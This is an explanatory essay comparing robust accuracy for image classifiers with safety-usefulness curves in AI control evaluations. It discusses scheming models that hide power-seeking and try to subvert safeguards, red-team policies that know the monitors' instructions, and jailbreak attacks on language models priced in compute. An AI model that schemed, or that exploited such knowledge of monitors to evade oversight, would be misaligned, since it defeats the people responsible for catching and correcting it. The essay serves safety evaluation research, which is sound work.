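# Robust accuracy and safety-usefulness curves: two ways of measuring safety against an adversary

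## What the two kinds of result report

Two areas of research measure how well an AI system holds up against an opponent who wants it to fail. Research on adversarial examples, which developed around image classifiers, studies inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. It usually reports robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a fixed limit. Research on AI control, which is about ten years younger, studies measures meant to keep a deployment (a model in use, with its tools and safeguards) safe even if the model is trying to subvert them. It usually reports one number for how safe the deployment stays when the model follows a hostile plan from testers, and another for how much useful work gets done when the model behaves well.

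Both kinds of result come out as percentages, which makes them look more alike than they are.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a picture of a panda that a classifier correctly labels "panda". Someone can change the pixel values slightly to create an adversarial example, a picture that looks identical to the original to a person but that the classifier labels incorrectly.

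The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class. They found such changes for every sample they tried on every network they studied. AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, labelled a whole set of altered pictures "ostrich". The present tradition of tiny, bounded changes to images starts with this paper, though people had attacked learning systems before. In 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on a spam filter at an MIT conference, one of which worked but was impractical.

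A comparison in that paper shows why robustness to an adversary needed its own measure. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. The direction of a change affects accuracy much more than its size does, so testing with random noise, even heavy noise, will miss the problem.

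To define a "small" change, testers use a norm, which is a rule that gives the size of a change as a single number. The course notes for MIT's *lecture 11* describe the two common choices. The infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The 2-norm is the Euclidean distance between the old image and the new one, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured by the norm the tester has stated.

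*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with fixed budgets. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the budgets are ε = 8/255 in the infinity norm and ε = 0.5 in the 2-norm. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so 8/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by eight steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Moving all of them by eight steps changes the image by a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times the 2-norm budget. The 2-norm budget lets an attacker move a single value by 127 steps if the others stay fixed, which the infinity-norm budget rules out. Because each budget allows changes that the other forbids, a robustness figure is close to meaningless without its norm and ε.

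### Robust accuracy

Szegedy's group fixed the outcome, a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change that produced it. Robust accuracy turns this round: the tester fixes the size of the change and counts how many inputs survive. Write $f(x)$ for the class the model picks for input $x$, $y$ for the correct class, δ for the attacker's change, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Over $n$ test inputs,

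$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i]$$

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is an average of worst cases. The minimum is inside the sum, so the attacker can look at each image and choose a change specifically for it. An image scores 0 if any permitted change makes the model err, even if millions of others would not. Leaving the image unchanged is always permitted, so an image the model gets wrong without an attack also scores 0, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

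Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea the form that most later work uses. Their measure of a model with parameters θ is

$$\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes. Put in a loss that equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and ρ becomes one minus robust accuracy. The formulation is older than the problem: Mądry and colleagues trace it through robust optimisation back to the statistician Abraham Wald. What they added for neural networks was the insistence on writing down the set $\mathcal{S}$ before claiming any defence, so that a claim covers every attack within the set and not only the attacks that somebody happened to try.

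Nobody can check every permitted change to an image for a large network, so testers run attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might make the network misclassify some of those images.

Suppose a tester reports 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in the infinity norm. Out of 1,000 images, the classifier gets 937 right without an attack. For 737 of those, the attacks found no permitted change that made it err. The attacks caused errors on the other 200, and the classifier got the remaining 63 wrong even without an attack. A tester could also report the same result as the attack success rate over the images the classifier originally got right, which is 200 out of 937, or 21%.

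The figure of 737 is realistic. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Mądry's best network for the same dataset had reached 46% against the strongest attacks of 2017. Ordinary networks do far worse. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined one with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Judged on clean accuracy alone, it would look better than the classifier in the example.

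The definition assumes that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* gives some reason to doubt this at the top of the scale, because people also got many of the altered images wrong that the best network did. Some of the 263 failures in the example may therefore be on pictures that no longer have a clear right answer, and the highest achievable score may be below 100%.

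### Scheming, and the two policies of a control test

In AI control nobody is tampering with the inputs. The suspect is the model.

*The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is about the risk of models scheming, which means intentionally choosing actions that maximise their chance of eventually seizing power. A scheming model would hide this and work against any test or safeguard that threatened to expose it. A company can try to ensure that its models are not scheming, which is the aim of alignment, or that they would be unable to cause a catastrophe even if they were, which is the aim of control. Redwood Research compares control to how a security-minded firm plans on the assumption that some of its employees are compromised, because ruling that out for every employee is too hard.

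The tradition is young. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) credits the tradition's basic experiment, the control evaluation, to a 2023 Redwood study by Greenblatt and colleagues, which tried the method in a simple programming setting. The post making the general case followed on the forum LessWrong in January 2024.

A control evaluation is meant to find out what a scheming model would manage to do, but the testers have no confirmed schemer to test, so they use a red-team policy instead. A policy is a rule for how the model acts in each situation it meets, and the red-team policy is hostile behaviour that testers put in place of the model's own. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version in which a human red team takes control of every untrusted model in the scenario and tries to cause a safety violation. "Untrusted"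 means only that nobody can rule out scheming. The honest policy is the model's behaviour when it is trying to do its task. Testers run the deployment under each policy with the same safety measures, and the two sets of runs give the two numbers.

### Safety and usefulness

The cleanest definitions of those numbers are in the appendix of Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. Let $U$ be the utility of the deployment, meaning how good its results are by the lights of the people deciding about it. Then

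$$\text{safety}=\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{scheming}]\qquad\text{usefulness}=\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{not scheming}]$$

Both are expected values, and they cover the two possibilities between them. Weight the first by the probability that the model is scheming and the second by the probability that it isn't, add them, and the sum is the expected utility of the whole deployment. (The appendix offers other definitions of usefulness as well, including one based on the developer's speed of progress.)

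Nobody can measure the utility of a scheming model's deployment directly, so Redwood Research approximates safety by the chance of catastrophe given that the model is scheming. The post is open about what this takes for granted: that if the model is a schemer, the risk of catastrophe swamps everything else about the deployment. A line of algebra makes the point plainer. Suppose a catastrophe costs $C$, and everything else a schemer does is worth next to nothing compared with $C$. Then

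$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{scheming}]\approx -C\cdot P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{scheming})$$

and any measure that lowers the probability raises the expected utility in proportion. If instead a schemer could do a great deal of damage short of catastrophe, say by quietly spoiling the work it was given, the approximation would leave that damage out.

The post's wording is a little loose, since it equates safety with the chance of catastrophe, and on that reading a higher score would be worse. On the control axis safety is one minus that chance. With the testers' substitutes in place, the quantities they actually measure are:

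$$\text{safety}=1-P(\text{defined serious failure}\mid\text{red-team policy})$$

$$\text{usefulness}=\text{value of the work done under the honest policy, safety measures included}$$

Control evaluations use a red-team policy in place of a scheming model, and a failure that testers can stage and count in place of a catastrophe. Either substitution can make the risk look smaller than it is. In its post on control, Redwood Research roughly estimated that if an evaluation directly puts the chance of catastrophe below 1%, the real risk given a scheming model is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself may have gone wrong. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but Redwood has the most reason to trust the method.

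Redwood recommends counting a run as a success for the safety measures if they catch the model attacking, because the company then knows it has a serious problem and is far more likely to shut the model down. A hostile policy may therefore have attacked in every run even when the safety score is high.

Suppose a deployment is plotted at (85, 90) on a chart with usefulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. The 85 means that, with a well-behaved model, the deployment delivers 85% of the value the same model would deliver without safety measures. The safety measures account for the missing 15%. The 90 means that 90% of the red-team runs, which use the hostile policy, finished without the defined failure, and the other 10% had it.

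The 10% applies only if the model is scheming. The test does not measure how likely that is, so the 10% is not the overall chance that the deployment ends in disaster. Robust accuracy has the same limit, since it assumes that somebody attacks every image and does not measure whether anybody will. The 85 applies only if the model is honest, so it does not measure how much work a company would get out of a schemer. A company that caught its model attempting sabotage would presumably take it offline, for a while at least, and the 85 does not account for that.

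### Side by side

| | Robust accuracy | Control result |
|---|---|---|
| Who the adversary is | Someone outside the model who tampers with its inputs | The model, with a red-team policy in its place |
| What the adversary may change | Each input, by up to ε in a stated norm | The model's own outputs and actions, as far as its abilities reach |
| What counts as failure | One permitted change that leads to a wrong label | The defined serious failure, if it happens before the safety measures catch the model |
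| Where the cost of the defence appears | In clean accuracy, a separate figure | On the usefulness axis of the same chart |
| Number or curve | Usually one number at one ε | A set of points, often joined into a curve |

The two measures differ most in how they treat a single successful attack, a difference that the row on what the adversary may change does not show. Under robust accuracy, an input counts as a failure if even one attack on it succeeds. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* reports that the hostile program in the original control study sometimes produced code that got past every safety measure. The Redwood team measured how often this happened and used that proportion as their estimate of the risk, rather than scoring safety as zero.

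The two rules look like this when written as failure rates, with "fail" equal to 1 when the attack works and 0 when it doesn't:

$$\text{robust accuracy:}\quad \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\text{fail}(x,\delta)\Big]\qquad\qquad \text{control:}\quad \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{fail}(x,\pi(x))\big]$$

In the expression for control, π is a red-team policy and $x$ is a situation that the model meets in a run. The red team settles on its policy beforehand. It may study the general run of inputs, but Redwood Research does not let it see the particular ones in the test, and the policy has to come up with a working attack on each of them by itself. If π could be any rule whatever, the order of the two operations would make no difference, because the best rule would simply pick the most damaging action every time. What keeps the expressions apart is that π must be something the model can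 carry out. A norm limits the attacker in one field and the model's competence limits it in the other, so a control score may go out of date when the model improves, even if nobody has touched the safety measures. (How a single bad label compares with a failure of a whole deployment is a further question, with mathematics of its own.)

As early as 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* noted that no model had yet resisted adversarial attacks while keeping top accuracy on clean inputs. Croce's leaderboard lists both robust and clean accuracy for each model, but a reader has to find a comparable undefended model and subtract to see how much clean accuracy the defence lost. A control result already includes the corresponding loss of usefulness. The two control scores also constrain each other less. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, whereas a deployment that refuses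 to do anything would score 0 for usefulness and 100 for safety.

Control results tend to come as curves because most defences have a setting that a company can tighten or relax, and each setting gives its own operating point, such as (85, 90). The trade-off curve is the line through the operating points that no other tested setting beats on both safety and usefulness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes the purpose of control procedures as achieving the best balance between usefulness and safety. Research on adversarial examples also has a curve, the robustness-perturbation curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε. Increasing ε makes the attacker stronger without changing the defence, whereas moving along the trade-off curve changes the defence's setting.

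*The changing north star of AI control*, a LessWrong post, raises the concern that the trade-off curve is becoming a number that researchers can optimise and publish without getting any faster at catching a scheming model in real use. The post argues mostly by analogy with a measure in another branch of AI safety that absorbed a lot of effort and achieved little, so it shows a risk rather than an existing failure. It is right that neither axis includes time. A run in which the safeguards catch the model within a minute gets the same score as one in which they take a week, provided the defined failure does not happen first.

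## Setting the limits on the attacker

An attacker with no limits can defeat any defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists what such an attacker might do to an image classifier: flip bits in the network's weights, corrupt the data on its way in, or alter the picture until it shows something else. Defences against adversarial examples aren't designed to survive all of these attacks, so a measurement starts from a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For image classifiers, the threat model usually lets the attacker change the image by at most ε, measured in a chosen norm.

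### Where 8/255 comes from

The budget has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. Carlini and colleagues give upper bounds for the infinity norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Noise of size 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, though people can often still read a handwritten digit at 0.3. The usual CIFAR-10 budget, 8/255, is about 0.03, well below these bounds. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the RobustBench leaderboard uses half that budget, 4/255.

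Croce and colleagues took both thresholds from earlier papers, on the grounds that the true label should stay the same everywhere within the budget.

The tester chooses a norm to match the kind of tampering they have in mind. The 0-norm counts how many values the attacker changes, regardless of size, and the 1-norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so both suit an attacker who concentrates on a few places. Carlini and colleagues suggest the 0-norm for data made of yes-or-no features. For malware, they doubt that the size of the change matters, since the attacker only needs a program that still does its damage and gets past the detector.

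The convention made results comparable across papers. Before the leaderboard, a reader comparing 60% in one paper with 65% in another often had to work out whether the budgets, norms and attacks matched. Croce and colleagues fixed all three, ran the standard attacks themselves on every submission, and published more than 120 evaluations in which a higher number meant a better result on the same test. The convention has lasted. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses a budget of 4/255, then repeats the comparison at 8/255 because natural-image benchmarks commonly use that value, and finds the same trends. Repeating a result at a second budget takes little extra work and would catch a conclusion that holds at only one of the two.

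Critics object that there is no particular reason to choose these values. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a rigorous justification in the literature, found none, and suspect that the choices are "purely empirical". Their objection to the same-label argument, that it sets an upper limit on ε but gives no reason to pick a particular value below it, seems right. If no change of eight steps alters what a picture shows, then no change of five or seven steps does either, and perhaps no change of ten.

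The task can provide a reason for choosing a particular ε. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies attacks on machine-learning classifiers for paper ballots, sets ε by what a person would notice, which gives readers a clear basis for disputing the values. It treats changes under 8/255 as unnoticeable on a screen and changes under 16/255 as unnoticeable in the physical world.

The argument for small norm budgets is modest, despite their popularity. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded attacker "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. They keep it because it is well defined, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. On this view, low scores are informative, but a model with a high score still has to be tested against less restricted attackers.

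### Altered images that also fool people

Even a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change some pictures so much that their original label no longer fits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates that this happens to about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, based on people's answers on the images that had fooled the paper's best network. That would put a person's score near 90%. The paper also fits curves to the results of networks of many sizes, trained on data of varying amount and quality, and these curves level off near 90% too. Getting a network to the human level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024.

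If the highest possible score is 90%, the best network's 73.7% is about 82% of that maximum. Of its 263 failures per 1,000 images, around 100 would be on images that no longer have a correct answer.

The 90% is a rough figure, though. The human study was small, and it measured how well people do against an attack aimed at a network rather than at them. The share of spoiled images probably also depends on the network. Earlier experiments that the paper cites found that people were easier to trick when the attacked network was itself robust. As networks improve, the changes that still fool them may increasingly look like changes to the picture's subject, and the ceiling at a given ε would then fall.

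Since the problem is images whose meaning has changed, one remedy is to drop ε and require only that the meaning stay the same. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models this way, using geometric masks, pasted-in objects, changes of artistic style and other plainly visible alterations. To check that the images still had a right answer, they showed six people pictures covered by one of the masks at several strengths. The six averaged over 93% accuracy at every strength, while several of the models did much worse even at the lightest. The check is persuasive for that mask and the ten easily distinguished classes used, but it does not cover the other alterations. The method also requires people to check the images, whereas a tester using a norm can calculate the size of the change directly.

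A good score within ε also doesn't show how a model classifies images outside it. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist changes of 4/255 and generated 1,008 images on which pairs of them confidently disagreed. They asked 60 people to choose between the two classifiers' labels. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority choice of other participants did so 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

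The first of these results follows partly from the experiment's design. The two classifiers gave opposite answers on every image, so exactly one of them agreed with each person's answer, and the average over the four had to be 50%. The more robust classifiers could still have agreed with people more often, but none of the four did noticeably better than the rest, even though their robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robustness within the budget had evidently not given these models the same category boundaries as people.

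### When the ranking depends on ε

Suppose two models are up for comparison under the infinity norm, with ε counted in steps of 1/255.

| | Robust accuracy at ε = 8 | Robust accuracy at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 20% |
| Model B | 62% | 35% |

A leads by eight points on a leaderboard at ε = 8, but B leads by fifteen at ε = 16. If accuracy falls in a straight line between the two budgets, A loses 6.25 points per step and B about 3.4, and they meet near ε = 10.8 with 52.6% each. Both rankings are correct. The smallest change that fools A is between 8 and 16 steps on half of the test images, so whether those images count for or against A depends on which budget the tester chose.

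The robustness-perturbation curve avoids the choice by plotting robust accuracy at every budget. Carlini and colleagues were already recommending it in 2019. Drawing one does not require a new attack for each value of ε. For each image $i$, the tester looks for the smallest change that makes the model err and records its size, $d_i$, with $d_i=0$ if the model errs without any change. The curve is then

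$$r(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[d_i>\varepsilon]$$

which is just the share of images that need a change bigger than ε. Like any robust accuracy measured with attacks, the measured curve is an upper bound.

The curve can also reveal a weak attack, because true robust accuracy cannot rise as the attacker's budget grows. An attacker allowed 16 steps can make every change that an attacker allowed 8 can. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports one network whose measured robust accuracy rose from 0 at 64/255 to 45.3% at 255/255. The attack must therefore have worked less well at the larger budget.

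Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured how much crossing curves affect the ranking of defences. They took 30 published defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and attacked each on 1,000 images under the 0-, 1-, 2- and infinity norms, using attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. They also ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and ranked the defences at each. Under the 2-norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places across the budgets. Under the infinity norm, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two.

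Counting changes in rank exaggerates the reordering a little, because a few images can decide the order where curves run close together. But some of the reversals are large. At the standard 2-norm budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained only against infinity-norm changes scored 71.1%, while one trained against three norms at once scored 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second network scored higher than the first.

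### Ranking without a chosen ε

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to rank models in a single order. It compares each model with an imaginary best defence, which has, for each image, the largest $d_i$ that any model in the pool achieved. They call the curve through these values the defence frontier. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier, so a model that was the hardest to fool on every image would score 100%.

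A short piece of algebra shows what this measures. An image adds 1/n to the height of the curve from ε = 0 up to its own $d_i$ and nothing after that, so it adds $d_i/n$ to the area, and

$$\text{area}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i\qquad\qquad \text{index}(m)=\frac{\sum_i d_i(m)}{\sum_i \max_{m'} d_i(m')}$$

where $m$ is the model under test and $m'$ runs over the pool. The area is the average size of the smallest fooling change. The bottom line of the fraction is the same for every model, so ranking by the index is the same as ranking by that average. A strong newcomer to the pool lowers everybody else's score without changing their order, and a score of 80% from one pool cannot stand next to a score of 80% from another.

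An average doesn't show how the values are spread. Suppose one model errs on half the images without any attack, and an attacker needs 20 steps to fool it on the rest. On a second model, the attacker needs exactly 10 steps for every image. Both models have an area of 10, but the first scores 50% at both ε = 8 and ε = 12, while the second drops from 100% to 0%.

Something like this happens in the published ranking. Under the infinity norm, the CIFAR-10 network that came first on the index, with 87.7%, came only third at the standard budget of 8/255. Its robust accuracy there was 66.5%, against 67.8% for the two networks ahead of it, a gap of 13 images in 1,000. It must make up for this at other budgets, but the index does not show which.

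The area also gives the largest budgets as much weight per step as the smallest. In the example, we can assume a clean accuracy of 94% for model A and 85% for model B, join the known points with straight lines, and extend each curve at its last slope until it reaches zero. A then has the larger area up to ε = 16 (1,016 against 976, in percentage points times steps), but B has the larger area over the whole range (1,158 against 1,048), so B would rank higher on the index. B's advantage comes entirely from changes larger than 16/255, which people can see.

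The index replaces the choice of a single ε with another choice, to weight every budget equally up to the point where the frontier reaches zero. That may be a sensible default for somebody with no particular attacker in mind. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise anyone choosing between two defences to ask which part of the curve matters for their use, and a person who can answer that has more or less chosen an ε.

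The ranking of networks also depends on the norm used to limit the attacker's changes. The network that ranks first under the infinity norm ranks 14th of 20 under the 1-norm and 16th under the 2-norm. A network trained against 1-norm changes ranks first under that norm and 16th under the infinity norm.

### Pricing an attack in compute

An attacker who wants a language model to write something harmful can type anything and doesn't need to keep changes to the input small. Some researchers doubt that the permitted attacks can be formally defined. Testers usually limit the number of attempts instead and report the attack success rate after, say, ten queries.

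Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that a fixed limit on queries treats a model that fails on the first try and one that fails only on the tenth as equally unsafe. It also counts every query as the same effort, however much computation it takes. They borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where engineers rate a system by how much computation it takes to break. They count FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) instead of queries, in units of a trillion (TFLOPs).

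The researchers build their risk-compute curve one query at a time. The attack sends a prompt, the target answers, and a separate language model judges whether the answer is harmful. The attempt stops at the first harmful answer or when the queries run out. For each query limit up to ten, the researchers calculate the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded and the average compute it has used by then, which gives one point on the curve. They summarize the curve by the compute at which the success rate first reaches 50%.

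The experiment tested ten models on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, using ten random seeds. The attacks used stock templates, a second language model that keeps rewriting the request, or a search that uses the target's gradients (information about how its output responds to each part of the input). Models with nearly the same attack success rate differed considerably in the resources needed to attack them.

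| Attack | Target model | Success within 10 queries | Compute to 50% success (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Tulu3-Base, 8 billion parameters | 100% | 11.2 |
| Rewriting | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 97% | 38.9 |
| Templates | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 99% | 8.2 |
| Templates | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 98% | 13.4 |

The rewriting pair is better evidence for the method. The two targets are about the same size, so a query to either takes about the same compute, and the 3.5-fold difference must come mostly from the attack needing more queries to succeed against Qwen2.5. The attack success rates, 100% and 97%, show almost none of this difference.

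The template pair is harder to interpret, because the larger model has six times as many parameters. A pass through a model takes about $2NL$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $L$ the length of the text in tokens, so a bigger target takes more compute per query even if it resists no better. The effect is strongest for the gradient-based search, which runs the target more than a hundred times at each step. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion versions of Qwen2.5, the compute this search needed to reach 50% rose 20-fold, from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs, while the model grew about 15-fold. Most of the rise comes from running a larger network. By a rough calculation that allows for the judge's fixed compute, resistance accounts for a factor of 1.3 to 2. Some of this resistance is real, because the success rate within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, and model size has no direct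 effect on that rate.

Counting the judge's compute distorts the figures in the other direction, because an attacker who reads the answers in person would not need it. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads more text than the target writes, so judging accounts for nearly all of the 8.2 TFLOPs in the table for the smallest target. The totals also don't quite fit the formula. At the input lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, one verdict would take about 29 TFLOPs by itself. The numbers are better for comparing targets of similar size than for estimating how much compute an attack takes.

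These curves can cross, just as robustness-perturbation curves do. Under the rewriting attack, the ordinary version of Qwen3-4B was safer at low compute, but a version with extra safety training was safer once the attacker had used more. The kind of attack also matters, much as the norm does. Under the gradient-based search, the extra safety training made the model less safe. The safety-trained version reached 50% at 189 TFLOPs, while the ordinary version never reached it within the ten steps. An average over all requests also hides differences between categories of harm. For the safety-trained version under the template attack, the compute needed to reach 50% varied about fivefold between categories.

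Robust accuracy measures whether a damaging change exists within the perturbation budget, and deliberately ignores how much compute an attacker needs to find it. Carlini and colleagues want testers to assume an attacker who will take as long as necessary, and they remark that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000. The risk-compute curve measures how much compute a particular method needs to find a damaging prompt, and an attacker with a better method may need less. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to the defences, so their figures are closer to the most compute an attacker would need than to the least.

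### Limits on a red-team policy

A control evaluation has no ε to limit the attacker. The cost of compute hardly deters a scheming model either, because the company runs the model on its own hardware. The testers limit the red-team policy with rules written in words, and the model's own competence also limits it.

Some of the rules concern knowledge. In a deployment where a model writes code, the red-team policy might know that a second model reviews every change, or it might also know the reviewer's exact instructions. Others concern reach, such as whether the policy can edit only the code it was asked to work on or can get at the logs as well. The rest concern attempts: one task or a thousand, and whether a failed attack ends the run. (How risk builds up over repeated attempts is a separate calculation.)

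The older field's principle about what the attacker knows carries over well. Carlini and colleagues hold that testers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, and that a defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by probing the system. A random draw that decides which outputs a human will inspect meets both conditions if the company makes a fresh draw each time. The wording of the reviewer's instructions may not, if the model can find it in a file or work it out from which changes get rejected.

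No common scale ranks all attackers by strength. Attackers limited under the same norm can be ranked, because one who may change each pixel by 16 steps can do everything that one limited to 8 can. Two sets of rules for a red team can be ranked only if one allows everything the other does. Suppose one deployment has a safety score of 95 against a policy that knew the reviewer's instructions but could attack only once. Another has a score of 90 against a policy that knew nothing about the reviewer but could attack on fifty tasks. Neither policy had all the advantages of the other, so the scores do not show which deployment is safer. Infinity-norm and 2-norm results are hard to rank against each other for the same reason, but image researchers can avoid the problem by agreeing on a norm.

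Testers can still change one rule at a time. For example, they can hold the attacker's knowledge and reach fixed, vary the number of attempts from one to fifty, and plot safety against attempts. The curve can't rise as long as the attacker is free to leave extra attempts unused. If two deployments are tested under the same fixed rules, plotting both on one chart would show whether their curves cross.

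## Finding the strongest attack

Once testers have set the limits on an attacker, they must look for the most damaging attack within those limits. They can rarely be sure they have found it, so the score they publish depends partly on how well they searched.

### Upper and lower bounds

For any one image, a tester can end up in one of three positions. An attack may have turned up a permitted change that makes the classifier err, and then the image is certainly vulnerable. A proof may have shown that no permitted change does so, and then the image is certainly safe. Otherwise nobody knows. A score from attacks counts the undecided images as robust. A score from proofs, known as certified accuracy, counts them as failures. The true figure lies between the two:

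$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

A better attack lowers the right-hand side, and a better proof raises the left-hand side. Croce and colleagues note that calculating the middle term exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method stays fast as the network grows.

A certificate can show that a network's accuracy under attack is very close to its true robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, at the usual budget of 8/255. Only about 40 of the 10,000 test images are neither proven robust nor broken by the attack. The leaderboard's top network has 73.71% accuracy under attack, but its entry includes no certificate, so without further proof its robust accuracy could be anything from 0 to 73.71%.

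The certified network has much lower clean accuracy. It classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, against 93.68% for the top network. Part of that gap comes from age and size, since the certified network has five layers and dates from 2020. But a larger, uncertified network from 2019 already had 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% accuracy under attack. Anyone who chose the certified network over it at the time gave up 45 points of clean accuracy and 27 points of apparent robustness for a guarantee.

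On easier data, a network can be robust and still have high clean accuracy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) report a network for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, that has 98.38% clean accuracy and 93.96% accuracy under attack, where the proven minimum is 93.32%. It was the hardest to attack of the nine MNIST networks they tested.

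Proofs usually need a network designed with the proof in mind. On other networks, the robust accuracy that can be proved tends to be far below the true robust accuracy, which is why RobustBench ranks models using attacks alone. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof covers only the particular images somebody checked, not the next image the classifier receives, so it is weaker than the guarantees that cryptographers prove for a whole system.

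### AutoAttack

Most robustness figures are therefore upper bounds, and how tight they are depends on the attack. Before 2020, researchers generally chose and tuned the attacks on their own defences. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove those choices by using the same settings for every network.

Two of its four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent, the most common way to attack an image classifier. The attacker calculates which small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, trims the result to fit the budget, and repeats. The two versions use different losses. Another attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The last, Square Attack, tries random changes and needs only the classifier's output scores, with no gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four:

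$$\text{accuracy under attack}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in A}\;\mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i))=y_i]$$

where $A$ is the set of attacks and $a(x_i)$ is the altered image that attack $a$ produces. Adding an attack to $A$ can lower the score but never raise it.

The variety matters because a single attack can fail completely. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 defence whose robust accuracy was 89.48% under one version of projected gradient descent, 35.82% under Square Attack and 0% under the other two attacks. The defence's own paper had reported 31.4%. Each of these figures is a valid upper bound on the defence's true robust accuracy, but only the 0% result establishes what that accuracy is.

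Croce and Hein found the cause of one such failure. Another network assigned such high confidence to its answers that changing the pixels hardly changed the loss. The computer rounded nearly all of the gradient to zero, which left the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein divided the network's output scores by a constant, which changes no decision because the highest score stays the highest. This restored the gradient, and the measured robustness dropped sharply. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. The network is no harder to fool, but the usual search method no longer works on it.

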